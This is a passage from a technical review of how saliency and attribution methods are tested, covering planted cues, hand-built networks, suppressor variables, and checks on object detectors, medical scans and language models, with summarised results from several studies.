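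More generally, suppose each picture keeps its original label with probability r and otherwise gets the opposite one. A network that ignores the cue then has an expected accuracy of at most

$$p^*=\max(r,\,1-r),$$

which is 50% for r = 0.5. Luck could help on a small test set, but the chance of guessing at least 19 of 20 labels correctly is only 0.00002, and each network here had about 200 test pictures.

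Besides watermarks, the cues were blurred edges, a darker centre, a stripe of shifted colour and a stripe of noisy pixels. Zhou and colleagues trained 100 ResNet-34 networks and kept the 70% that were more than 95% accurate. They measured the share of all attribution that fell on the region F where the cue can appear,

$$\text{Attr}(F)=\frac{\sum_{i\in F}|s_i|}{\sum_i|s_i|},$$

where sᵢ is the score of pixel i. This share should be close to 100% however small the region is. None of the five methods (the gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP) achieved that consistently. SHAP did best, with an average of 69% when the region covered 40% of the picture. Spreading the credit evenly over all pixels would have given 40%.

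The region has to include places where a cue is missing. If positive pictures have a watermark at the top and negative ones at the bottom, a network may classify a picture as negative because its top edge is blank. Credit for the blank edge is then correct, but a score based only on the visible watermark would count it as a mistake. The methods often detected the presence of a watermark better than its absence. For instance, LIME can paint over a watermark but cannot add a missing one.

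SHAP also gave less credit to watermarks in smaller type, which users most need help finding because they are easy to miss. The networks must have relied more on the cue as they became more accurate during training, but only SHAP's score for watermarks rose steadily with accuracy.

When r is above 0.5, the birds become partly informative again and no single share is correct. Zhou and colleagues therefore compared the maps with Shapley values calculated from accuracy. With r = 0.7, a perfect network has an accuracy of 1 when the input includes the cue, at most 0.7 when it includes only the bird, and 0.5 when it includes neither. The cue's Shapley value is then at least ½[(1 − 0.5) + (1 − 0.7)] = 0.4 of the total gain of 0.5, or 80%. Many maps gave the cue less than this minimum, including SHAP's maps for cues other than watermarks.

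### Obvious cues and unsuspected ones

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo and colleagues put every bird in front of a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest, so the cue was a background that filled most of the picture. The trained network could tell the two backgrounds apart with 97% accuracy when no animal was present. The researchers then compared the maps from 15 methods with two versions of the right answer. The first was a mask that gives all credit to the background. The second multiplied this mask by the method's own attribution for the same background without an animal.

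| Method | SSIM with the plain mask | SSIM with the weighted mask |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Gradient | 0.62 | 0.83 |
| LIME | 0.59 | 0.88 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| VarGrad | 0.075 | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 0.063 | 0.89 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods do reveal the background cue. The weighted mask is weak evidence for this because it largely compares each method with itself. An edge detector would also do well, since it draws the background the same way whether or not an animal stands in front of it. VarGrad has the best score on this mask and nearly the worst on the plain one.

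Zhou and colleagues make the more basic objection that neither mask is a known answer. They trained a network on the same kind of data and found that it was accurate on the backgrounds alone and also on the animals alone, so a map that highlights the dog may be right.

The 54 participants who acted as quality testers in the 2020 study also rated whether a dog-breed classifier that relied on the background was ready to sell, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). With gradient or SmoothGrad maps, the median rating was 2, compared with 4 for a normal classifier. With integrated gradients, the median was 3 for both classifiers. Most participants noticed that the maps did not highlight what they had expected, but some recommended the classifier anyway.

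The bamboo forest background was visible, and the researchers who compared the maps with the masks already knew it was the cue. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied what happens when the user does not suspect the cue. They added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to X-rays of hands and knees and to photographs of dogs. To check that a network relied on the cue, they added it to pictures that the network had assigned to other classes and counted how many the network reassigned to the cue's class. They classified a network as relying on the cue if it reassigned more than 85% of the pictures, and as normal if it reassigned fewer than 10% for every cue and class.

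The table gives the SSIM between each method's map of a tagged picture and a mask that highlights only the tag.

| Method | Hand X-rays, network relies on the tag | Hand X-rays, network ignores it | Dogs, network relies on the tag | Dogs, network ignores it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
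| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

Guided backpropagation seems to find the tag best, but it also highlights the tag most when the network ignores it. On the dog photographs, the gradient map looked more like the tag when the network ignored the tag than when it relied on it. A user who saw the tag highlighted would learn little about the network. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background, even to someone looking for it.

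Another 200 people then rated dog-breed classifiers on the same 1-to-5 scale. About half had trained a machine-learning model before. The experimenters warned only one of the two groups about possible false cues. The table gives the median ratings.

| What participants saw | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Cue model, no warning | Cue model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions and SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
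| Predictions and TCAV scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Predictions and the most influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only people who had both the warning and TCAV scores rejected the faulty model. SmoothGrad helped a little, since people who had it rated the faulty model 3 instead of 4. But a rating of 3 means undecided, and the model would probably have gone on sale.

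Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, object to using SSIM to compare attribution maps. In a toy task, they built an ideal explanation that highlighted the planted stripe exactly and a useless one made of random noise. An SSIM-based measure meant to show whether a method finds a known cue gave the ideal explanation 1.000 and the noise 0.965.

They replaced SSIM with a second network that predicts from a heatmap whether the model behind it relies on a cue. For each cue, they trained 100 models that relied on it and 100 that did not, using small pictures of simple shapes, and tested the second network on models it had not seen. Its accuracy was 80% for a small square, 83% for a stripe and 72% for noise over the whole picture, compared with 50% by chance. Accuracy was higher (84 to 90%) on pictures that belonged to the cue's class but did not contain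 the cue.

Heatmaps therefore contain information about a hidden cue that people often miss, but it is less clear that anyone could use that information. The second network learned from models with the same cue, so the cue was unknown only in the sense that nobody described it in words. A hospital that had never thought about tags would have no such models for training a second network.

### Networks with hand-set weights

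Zhang and colleagues argue in *AttributionLab* that training always leaves some doubt about what a network has learned. In one of their examples, objects in the centre and at the edge of a picture both determined the label, but the trained network reached 100% accuracy using only the objects at the edge. The researchers therefore chose the network's weights themselves.

Their main network names the most common colour among several patches on a plain background. It starts by recognising whole numbers. For a whole number x, the expression

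$$I_{>i}(x)=\text{ReLU}\bigl(\text{ReLU}(x-i)-\text{ReLU}(x-i-1)\bigr)$$

is 1 if x is greater than i and 0 otherwise. The unit ReLU(I₍>4₎(x) − I₍>5₎(x)) is then 1 only when x is 5, because 5 is greater than 4 but not greater than 5. Three such units check a pixel's red, green and blue values, and another adds their outputs and subtracts 2, so it responds only if all three match. Later layers count the matching pixels for each colour. The finished network has 17 layers and 675,033 weights, about half as many as a small trained network of the same general kind.

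Even a fully known calculation does not always have one correct attribution, as the example of min(x₁, x₂) showed. Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem by making every patch pixel change the output by the same amount and giving background pixels no effect. They measure how well a map matches the correct attribution with an F1 score, which combines precision (how much of the attribution falls on patch pixels) with recall (how much of the patches the map covers), and they require a score of at least 0.5.

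| Method | Passes | Fails |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, occlusion | With the true background colour as baseline | With black as baseline |
| LIME | With two of three programs for dividing up the picture | With the third |
| DeepSHAP | If the signs of the scores are ignored | If positive and negative scores are judged separately |
| Grad-CAM | For pixels that support the class | Not applicable, since it gives no negative scores |

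The true background was a very dark grey, with the value 20 on a scale of 0 to 255, so the black baseline differed from it only slightly. A setting can fail the test as well as a method, which is useful because a user can change the setting. DeepSHAP failed more seriously. It found the right pixels but gave neighbouring pixels of the same colour opposite signs, so a user could not tell evidence for the class from evidence against it.

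The same network can test the deletion and insertion scores. Zhang and colleagues built one version that ignores unfamiliar colours and another that responds to them unpredictably, as a trained network might. They then compared each metric's ranking of the methods with the ranking based on the known answer.

| Metric | Rank correlation, unfamiliar colours ignored | Rank correlation, unpredictable response |
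|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| Deletion | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Sensitivity-n | 0.81 | 0.65 |

This is direct evidence that off-distribution inputs distort such metrics, since nothing else about the network changed. The insertion metric was unreliable even without that distortion.

The test's obvious weakness is that nobody uses a colour-counting network in practice. Zhang and colleagues accept this and draw conclusions only from failures. If people apply a method to any convolutional network, it should work on this one, so a single failure counts against it. Their experiments do not cover transformers.

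### A feature that helps but carries no information

With generated data, the tester knows exactly how each feature relates to the label, but that isn't enough to determine which features deserve credit. In the example from the section on retraining, x₁ is signal plus noise, x₂ is the same noise, and the best model is x₁ − x₂. Suppose the signal, which is also the label, is 1 or −1, and the noise is −2, 0 or 2, with all six combinations equally likely.

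| Label | Noise | x₁ | x₂ | x₁ − x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | −2 | −1 | −2 | 1 |
| −1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| −1 | −2 | −3 | −2 | −1 |

Predictions from x₂ alone are no better than guessing. With x₁ alone, the answer is certain when x₁ is 3 or −3 and a guess otherwise, which gives an accuracy of two thirds. With both, the answer is always right. Statisticians call x₂ a suppressor variable, because it helps by cancelling noise in another feature. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives a medical example in which a disease may depend on blood pressure but not on age. Normal blood pressure rises with age, so a good model uses age to correct the reading.

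Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, worked out how common methods treat such a feature. The table shows the results of several of these methods for two rows of the example.

| Method | Scores at (3, 2) | Scores at (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (1, −1) | (1, −1) |
| Integrated gradients, baseline (0, 0) | (3, −2) | (1, 0) |
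| SHAP, treating the features as independent | (3, −2) | (1, 0) |
| SHAP, using the expected output given the known features | (1, 0) | (½, ½) |
| Pattern, the covariance of each feature with the output | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |

Only Pattern gives x₂ zero on every input. LIME and LRP also credit it, and this suppressor can get the largest score. In Wilming and colleagues' general version, the noise in the two features has standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and correlation c, and the weight of x₂ is −c·s₁/s₂ times that of x₁. With c = 0.8 and s₁ three times s₂, the weight of x₂, which carries no information, is 2.4 times that of x₁ in magnitude.

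Deletion tests cannot show whether crediting x₂ is a mistake. If the tester removes x₂ by setting its weight to zero, the model's mean squared error rises from 0 to 8/3, so an attribution map that credits x₂ looks faithful.

### True to the model or true to the data?

The title of a 2020 paper by Chen and colleagues states the choice: *True to the Model or True to the Data?* The sensitivity axiom requires an attribution that is true to the model to credit x₂, because changing the input from (3, 0) to (3, 2) lowers the output from 3 to 1. An engineer also needs to know that the model's output will be wrong if the instrument measuring x₂ breaks.

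*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) takes the opposite position, that a feature should count as important only if it is statistically related to the label. Haufe and colleagues defend this rule by pointing to how people use attributions. A doctor who sees a high score for age may conclude that old age raises the risk of the disease, or may reject a good model because age is known to be irrelevant. In hiring, a high score for sex could mean that the model discriminates, or that it uses sex to remove a bias from another feature.

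They can also answer the argument from the sensitivity axiom, because the input (3, 0) never occurs in the data. The noise changes both features together, for instance from (3, 2) to (1, 0), and the output stays at 1. The model therefore "depends" on x₂ if one imagines a faulty reading, but not if one imagines a change in the source of the noise.

A serious weakness of the rule is that it can miss features that are informative only in combination. Suppose the label is 1 if exactly one of two coins shows heads. Neither coin alone gives any information about the label, so the rule would score both at zero, although together they determine it. *cc-Shapley* (2026) makes the general objection that features can provide information together that none provides alone. Wilming and colleagues leave such interactions to future work.

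*cc-Shapley* traces the suppressor problem to collider bias, a link that appears between two unrelated causes once their common effect is known. Here the signal and the noise are the causes and x₁ is the effect. If x₁ is 1, noise of 0 means the label is 1, and noise of 2 means it is −1. This is why SHAP with expected outputs splits the credit equally at (1, 0). The data alone do not show which variable causes which, so correcting for this bias requires outside knowledge of the causes.

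A fidelity test needs an attribution that is true to the model, while someone looking for the causes of a disease needs one that is true to the data. Haufe and colleagues similarly describe a regulator, a doctor and a developer who each need different information, and conclude that no single explanation can serve all three. The distinction matters for benchmarks because an answer key made from generated data usually lists the features related to the label. Under such a key, a faithful method can lose points for crediting a suppressor or for leaving out a relevant feature that the network never learned to use.

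### Why object outlines are a weak substitute

Many studies compare maps with outlines that people have drawn around the labelled object. They measure how often the highest-scoring pixel lies inside the outline, or how much of the attribution falls there. The comparison needs no special training and works on ordinary photographs, but the outline doesn't show which parts of the image the network used.

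In BAM, the object network and the scene network receive the same picture with the same dog in it. A map that highlights the dog gets full marks for localisation on both networks, although the scene network is just as accurate without the dog. A correct map for a classifier that relies on a watermark would get almost no marks. Zhou and colleagues conclude that agreement with human judgement is evidence only that a map is plausible. Haufe and colleagues add that experts may accept a wrong map, or reject a correct one because the network has found a pattern that nobody knew about.

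Localisation scores are more useful when there is other evidence that the network uses the object. For example, two pictures may differ only in the labelled object, or the tester may have shown that the prediction stays the same on any background. The object's outline can then serve as the known answer, as in a planted-cue test.

### From planted cues to natural pictures

Yang and Kim see BAM as an easy test and expect a method that fails it to fail on harder data too. They do not claim that a method that passes will work on real photographs. Their expectation about failing methods is an assumption. A network trained on random labels has learned to ignore everything about birds, and a method could fail on such an unusual network yet work on an ordinary one.

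The results also vary with the kind of cue. SHAP was much better at finding watermarks than some other changes, and the methods that highlighted a hospital tag missed a blurred background. Planted cues are usually local, because the tester needs to know where the right answer is, but natural cues may not be. Adebayo and colleagues mention a network that was supposed to detect hip fractures but relied on the type of scanner, which can affect every pixel. Passing a watermark test is weak evidence that a method would reveal a cue like that.

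Some benchmarks try to make the planted feature more realistic, though they still cover only the situations their designers thought to include. In an April 2026 version of their paper, Haufe and colleagues list brain scans with artificial lesions and synthetic images in which the colour of an object's parts determines the class. They also cite a controlled study in which attribution methods favoured eye-catching parts of an image whether those parts were informative, irrelevant or absent from the training data. Yona and Greenfeld used semi-synthetic tasks of this kind to re-examine weight randomisation.

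Zhou and colleagues suggest a more modest use that does not require results to carry over from one dataset to another. Before explaining a model, its developers train a copy on their own data with an added cue that the copy is bound to use, and check that the attribution method finds the cue. A hospital worried about scanner types could imitate the difference between two scanners instead of adding a watermark. If the method misses a cue that the developers planted, they have little reason to trust it to find one they don't know about.

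## Images and text

Most of the experiments so far used networks that assign one label to each photograph. Object detectors, scan classifiers and language models have different outputs or kinds of features. The checks work the same way on them, but the tester first has to make new choices, which can determine whether an attribution method passes.

### Object detectors

An object detector labels each object it finds and draws a box around it. Each detection therefore has five outputs to explain: the class score and the four coordinates of the box. A street scene with ten detections would need 50 maps per attribution method.

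Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, extended Adebayo and colleagues' two randomisation tests to detectors. For weight randomisation they used Faster R-CNN, SSD512 and EfficientDet-D0, all trained on the everyday photographs of the COCO dataset, and judged the maps of 15 detections by eye. They looked for six signs that randomisation had changed a map as it should:

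- It does not look like the output of an edge detector.
- It does not highlight only the object in question.
- It covers more than one object.
- Its texture has changed.
- It has no artefacts, such as a chequered grid.
- The range of its scores has changed.

A method gained a point for each sign it showed and lost a point for each sign it lacked. It got an extra point if it showed at least one sign, so the highest possible score was 7.

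| Detector | Guided backpropagation, with or without SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients, with SmoothGrad or without |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientDet-D0 | 7 | 7 |
| SSD512 | 5 | 5 |
| Faster R-CNN | 1 | 5 |

Padmanabhan and colleagues conclude that the result depends more on the detector than on the attribution method. Part of the difference still comes from the method. Guided backpropagation differs from the plain gradient only at ReLUs, and EfficientDet-D0 has none. So the two methods are practically the same on this detector, and the plain gradient had already passed in 2018.

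SSIM had another weakness with Faster R-CNN. The maps produced after randomisation contained a chequered grid, and SSIM stayed high because the pattern was similar, even though the grid had moved across the picture.

The paper draws conflicting conclusions about Faster R-CNN. Its results section states that every method passes because the highlighted pixels, the texture and the SSIM all changed, but its figure captions and conclusion state that Faster R-CNN fails. Either reading is possible because the paper sets no threshold for how much change is enough.

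For the label test, the researchers trained another SSD detector on sonar images of marine debris, with random class labels and noise added to the box coordinates. No method failed the test. The map for a chain changed substantially, while other objects' maps changed mainly in strength and texture, so the researchers suggest testing each class separately. They ran this test only on SSD, so the evidence does not support their conclusion that only EfficientDet-D0 passes both tests.

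*Explaining Object Detectors via Collective Contribution of Pixels* (2024) applies weight randomisation to DETR, a transformer-based detector, and illustrates the test with one example. A single example can't show whether results differ between classes, as they did for the sonar images.

### Vision transformers and larger networks

A vision transformer usually cuts a picture into patches of 16 × 16 pixels, so a 224 × 224 picture becomes 196 patches. Because it has no final convolutional layer for Grad-CAM to use, testers take the activations after the last transformer block and arrange them in a 14 × 14 grid. Because these maps are coarse, the choice of similarity measure matters, as the conflicting scores for qZACH-ViT showed.

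In May 2026, Cedro and Chlebus (2026), in *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, compared 11 networks with between 6.9 and 302.8 million parameters. For their weight test, they gave ten randomly chosen layers new random weights, instead of working down from the top. They measured the change in the map as

$$\text{degradation}=1-|r|,$$

where r is the correlation between the maps before and after. The table shows some of the results on pet photographs, with 32 pictures for each of three random seeds.

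| Network | Gradient | Integrated gradients | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.788 | 0.688 | 0.619 |
| ResNet-101 | 0.890 | 0.803 | 0.575 |
| ResNet-50, trained from scratch | 0.848 | 0.713 | 0.593 |
| ResNet-50, pretrained on ImageNet | 0.998 | 0.994 | 0.904 |
| ViT-B/16 (transformer, 85.5 million parameters) | 0.832 | 0.800 | 0.693 |
| ViT-L/16 (transformer, 302.8 million parameters) | 0.785 | 0.801 | 0.571 |

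Pretraining mattered more than model size, which had no consistent effect. Most methods' maps changed more in the larger ResNets and DenseNets, but not in the larger transformer. The size comparison is also uneven, because ten layers are more than half of ResNet-18 but only about a tenth of ResNet-101.

Cedro and Chlebus take high degradation as evidence that a map depends on the learned weights, but pure noise would also have a degradation close to 1. If every score in a map changed sign, its degradation would be 0, the same as for an unchanged map, because the formula ignores the sign of the correlation. Grad-CAM had the lowest degradation on every network, perhaps because smooth, coarse maps are more likely to correlate by chance.

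They also shuffled the pixels of each test picture and measured the distance between its maps before and after. For the plain gradient, the distance was 0.003 on the ResNet-50 trained from scratch and 0.082 on the pretrained one. For Grad-CAM, it was 0.101 on ResNet-101 but 0.000 on both transformers. These distances grow with the size of the scores, so they are comparable between methods only if the maps have the same scale. The test also can't show that a map depends on the model, since shuffling the pixels would completely change the output of an edge detector, which doesn't use the model.

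*SEAMS*, a method from July 2026, looks for the smallest part of a picture that keeps a chosen output nearly unchanged when the rest is replaced with blurred and distorted copies of the picture. Its masks can look like edge drawings, so its developers, Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026), tested in *What Pixels Are Enough?* whether the masks depend on training. They computed masks for 100 ImageNet pictures, then randomised all the model's weights and computed the masks again. The overlap between the two sets (the Jaccard index) was 0.042, on a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical).

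| Masks compared | Overlap | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| One trained ViT-S/16, different random starts of the search | 0.56 to 0.62 | 0.84 to 0.87 |
| Two trained networks, ViT-S/16 and ConvNeXt-Tiny | 0.12 to 0.13 | 0.27 to 0.33 |
| A trained network and a fully random one | 0.042 | 0.278 |

The first row is a useful control because it shows how much the masks vary when the network stays the same. Random variation in the search is therefore unlikely to explain the low overlap with the random network. But the correlation of 0.278 is no lower than some correlations between two trained networks, so it provides little evidence about the effect of training.

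The overlap separates the cases better, although small masks seldom overlap much. Two randomly placed masks that each cover 8% of a picture would overlap by about 0.08/(2 − 0.08) = 0.042. The result is good evidence that SEAMS is not a fixed edge detector, but randomly placed masks would also have passed.

### Medical scans

Medical studies often use saliency maps to locate disease, so a wrong map is especially risky. In *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) tested eight methods on chest X-rays. They trained Inception v3 to detect a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) in one dataset of 10,675 images and pneumonia in another of 14,863.

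They ran the cascading test with an explicit pass threshold, which the 2018 version lacked. For each method, they averaged the SSIM between 50 random pairs of maps from the trained network. A method passed if the SSIM between its trained and fully randomised maps was below that average, meaning that randomising the weights changed a map more than switching to another patient's image did on average.

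| Method | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation, Guided Grad-CAM | Pass | Pass |
| Gradient, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients with SmoothGrad | Fail | Pass |
| Integrated gradients | Fail | Fail |
| XRAI, which adds up integrated gradients over whole regions | Fail | Fail |

On the pneumothorax images, this reverses the 2018 verdicts on the gradient and guided backpropagation. One likely reason is that Arun and colleagues judged the methods only after randomising the whole network, including the lower layers, and guided backpropagation does respond to changes in those layers. The threshold also differs by method, and it is very low for a noisy method because its maps for different patients hardly resemble each other. Integrated gradients is at a further disadvantage because its maps from the trained and randomised networks both contain the same patient's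 X-ray as a factor, while its maps for two different patients do not.

Grad-CAM's result has some support from an earlier study of the pneumonia data, *Assessing the validity of saliency maps for abnormality localization in medical imaging* (2020), in which Grad-CAM was the method most sensitive to randomising the model's parameters and to randomising the labels.

XRAI failed on both datasets, although it was the best of the eight methods at locating disease. It was also the only one to locate disease better than a single map, used for every patient, that averaged the marked areas in the training and validation images. On the pneumonia images, both SmoothGrad variants located the disease better when the network had random weights than when it was trained.

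Arun and colleagues also trained Inception v3 twice on the same data and compared the two networks' maps. On pneumothorax, the average SSIM ranged from 0.176 for SmoothGrad to 0.643 for XRAI, while two networks trained to outline the collapsed lung reached 0.976. Low agreement is not necessarily a fault of the method, since two classifiers may rely on different evidence. XRAI scores whole regions at once, which leaves many flat patches and raises SSIM in both this test and the weight test, so its high agreement is not clearly a merit.

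On another set of pneumothorax scans, Cedro and Chlebus's networks reached an AUC of 0.77 to 0.87. The researchers then selected as many top-scoring pixels as the outlined area contains, and only about 1 to 3% of them were inside it. A random ranking would do about as well, since the outlines cover 1.4% of the image on average.

They suspect that the networks rely on something else in the scans. Arun and colleagues give the example of a chest tube, which suggests that the patient has a collapsed lung, though much of the tube may lie outside the outline.

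Zeng, Perti and colleagues (2025) used larger features in *LAYER*, a study of back pain based on three-dimensional ultrasound scans of 113 people. They scored six layers of tissue by hiding each one and recording the change in the network's output. After they randomised the network's weights, the average score fell by a factor of about 1,500, from 0.125 to 0.0000845.

The size of the scores therefore depends on training, but the order of the layers may not. If a random network hardly responds to any input, all its scores will be tiny. Even a useless method that always split the change in output equally among the six layers would have passed. Comparing the order of the layers in the trained and random networks would have been more informative.

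### Tokens, words and sentences

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. An attribution can score tokens, words or whole sentences. The best choice depends partly on the length of the text, which varies widely even within one benchmark. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) collects seven text datasets in which people had marked the evidence for each answer. The average text has 16 tokens in one dataset and 4,761 in another. People marked phrases in the film review dataset and sentences in most of the others.

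If the scores are additive, a word's score can be the sum of its tokens' scores. Deletion effects do not add up in the same way, because a word may remain recognisable when either half is removed but not when both are.

Gradient methods also require choosing how to give each token a single score. The model turns each token into an embedding, a list of often several hundred numbers, and the gradient has one value for each number. Testers have combined these values in several ways. Suppose two tokens have the same embedding, (2, 2, −1), but different gradients.

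| Way of combining | Token A, gradient (0.5, −0.4, 0.1) | Token B, gradient (0.1, 0.1, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of absolute values (L1) | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| Length of the gradient vector (L2) | 0.65 | 0.17 |
| Mean | 0.07 | 0.1 |
| Sum of gradient × embedding | 0.1 | 0.3 |

Token A ranks as more important in the first two rows, and token B in the last two. L1 and L2 also lose the sign, so they do not show whether a word counts for or against the answer.

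In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) found a similar conflict in a real film review classified by the language model BERT. Gradient L2 gave the word "eastwood" the highest score in the review, while gradient times input and LIME both gave it the lowest. A developer could not have determined whether the model relied on actors' names by comparing the methods.

### Weight randomisation on text

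Kokhlikyan and colleagues ran the cascading test on integrated gradients with BERT, fine-tuned to classify SST-2 film reviews as positive or negative. The scores became dissimilar to the originals as soon as the top layer was randomised, with or without the factor (x − x′), which had preserved much of the picture's outline in the image tests. They conclude that attributions are more sensitive to weight randomisation on text than on images.

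They give two reasons. First, an embedding has no visible structure like the outline of a bird, so multiplying by it does not add a recognisable shape. Second, the method adds up the products for all the embedding's numbers, so positive and negative values largely cancel, whereas each pixel in an image keeps its own product.

This explanation is plausible, but the comparison is weak because it uses SSIM for images and cosine similarity for text. Kokhlikyan and colleagues also computed rank correlations for both. These fell to about zero on images once the last layer was random and stayed there. The median on text was also about zero, though individual results varied more. Integrated gradients was therefore about equally sensitive on images and text by the only measure used for both. The difference between text and images seems to lie mainly in how much of the input remains visible, not in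 how much the order of the scores depends on the weights.

### Deleting words

Deletion tests on text often use two scores from DeYoung and colleagues. Let r be the words that the explanation selects, and m(x)ⱼ the probability that the model gives its predicted class j for the text x. Then

$$\text{comprehensiveness}=m(x)_j-m(x\setminus r)_j,\qquad \text{sufficiency}=m(x)_j-m(r)_j.$$

Comprehensiveness is how much the probability drops when the tester removes the selected words, so higher is better. Sufficiency is how much it drops when the tester keeps only those words, so lower is better.

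Suppose a classifier gives the sentence "The acting was superb and the story moving" a 0.95 probability of being positive.

| Selected words | Probability without them | Comprehensiveness | Probability with only them | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| superb | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.93 | 0.02 |
| superb, moving | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.95 | 0 |
| the, was | 0.94 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.45 |

"Superb" is sufficient by itself but far from comprehensive, because "moving" supports the same answer. The explanation in the last row scores badly on both measures. Selecting the whole sentence would give a perfect sufficiency score of 0, and deleting the selected words would remove all the evidence, so a fair comparison needs explanations of the same length.

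ERASER's annotators usually marked enough evidence to justify the answer, but not always all of it, so DeYoung and colleagues had some of the texts marked exhaustively. Agreement with the annotators' marks measures plausibility, while the two deletion scores are meant to measure fidelity.

Deleting "superb" and "moving" leaves "The acting was and the story", which nobody would write. Training on ordinary reviews does not teach a model to respond sensibly to such a fragment. Hase, Xie and Bansal centred their argument on this problem in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021). Two classifiers trained from different random starting weights might agree on every ordinary review, yet give this fragment probabilities of 0.5 and 0.9. The comprehensiveness of the two words would then be 0.45 for one model and 0.05 for the other,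 only because their starting weights differed.

One remedy is to include texts with missing words in the training data, so that the model learns how to respond to them. This makes the deletion scores more meaningful, but only for models trained this way, so it doesn't help when testing a finished model that someone else trained.

Testers can also replace a word instead of deleting it. BERT has one special token for masked words and another for unknown words. When Bastings and colleagues ran LIME on BERT, it usually found the important words more reliably with the unknown-word token than with the mask token. They suspect this is because fine-tuning had included unknown words but no masks. Erasing words did worse on average than replacing them.

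### Planted shortcuts in text

To get a known answer, Bastings and colleagues inserted made-up tokens into real texts and let these tokens determine the label. They used three kinds of shortcut:

- A single token gives the label.
- A token gives the label only if a second special token also appears.
- Two tokens give the label by their order.

The last two imitate real cases. Earlier studies had found that when a film review contained a rating such as "3 out of 10", BERT largely ignored the rest of the text. No single word in such a rating gives the answer.

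The researchers added such examples to three datasets, making each 20% larger. For the shortcuts with two tokens, they also put one of the tokens into some ordinary texts without changing the labels, so that the token alone didn't indicate the label. They then trained BERT and an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads a text word by word. Both were at least 99.7% accurate on new texts in which only the shortcut gave the label. Models trained without the shortcuts were 50% accurate on these texts, so nothing else in them could have revealed the label.

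The score is the share of top-ranked tokens that are shortcut tokens, counting only the top token when the shortcut is a single token and the top two when it is a pair. The table gives the results for short film reviews.

| Method | LSTM, single token | LSTM, ordered pair | BERT, single token | BERT, ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, L2 | 0.95 | 0.51 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Gradient, mean | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.41 | 0.42 |
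| Gradient times input | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| LIME, 3,000 altered copies | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.77 |

The best method depends on the model. Gradient L2 was almost perfect on BERT, scoring at least 0.99 in seven of the nine combinations of dataset and shortcut, but on the LSTM it typically found only one token of a pair. Gradient times input did well on the LSTM and badly on BERT.

The mean did far worse than L2 on BERT, although both start from the same gradient, so a bad result may be due to how the gradient's values are combined. Bastings and colleagues think this explains why an earlier study that used the mean found single-token shortcuts in only 12 to 13% of cases.

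Integrated gradients depended heavily on the baseline. On BERT, the score for the single-token shortcut was 0.29 with a baseline of zeros, 0.71 with the mask token and 0.79 with the padding token that fills up short texts. For the ordered pair, the padding token gave only 0.14, so a tester who had tried only the single-token shortcut would have chosen the wrong baseline for the ordered pair.

These results come from one training run per model. The made-up tokens may be easier to find than an ordinary word that the model has learned to misuse, because they appear nowhere else. Bastings and colleagues warn that results may differ for models of another size or design. Gradient L2's good score on BERT is therefore weak evidence about how well it works on today's much larger language models.

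### Models that write long answers

A classifier has one score to explain, but a large language model writes an answer of many tokens. A tester can explain each token separately or the answer as a whole. For a prompt x and an answer y₁, …, y_T, the log-probability of the whole answer is the sum

$$\log p(y\mid x)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(y_t\mid x,\,y_1,\ldots,y_{t-1}).$$

Scoring an answer by the joint probability of its tokens lets the usual deletion tests use a single number, but it can hide effects that cancel. Suppose an answer has two tokens, and deleting a word from the prompt lowers the first token's probability from 0.5 to 0.25 but raises the second's from 0.4 to 0.8. The joint probability is 0.2 either way, so the word appears to have no influence, although it strongly affects the probability of each token.

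The formula also treats the earlier part of the answer as given. If a model has already written "The capital of France is", the next token may depend more on those words than on the prompt. The prompt's attribution for "Paris" could then be close to zero, even though the prompt led the model to begin the sentence. Letting the model write a new answer after each deletion includes this indirect influence, but the new answer may differ in wording and length, so the tester needs a way to compare the two answers.

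Which checks remain possible depends on what the provider's interface (API) returns.

| Access | Checks that remain possible |
|---|---|
| The weights | All of them, including weight randomisation |
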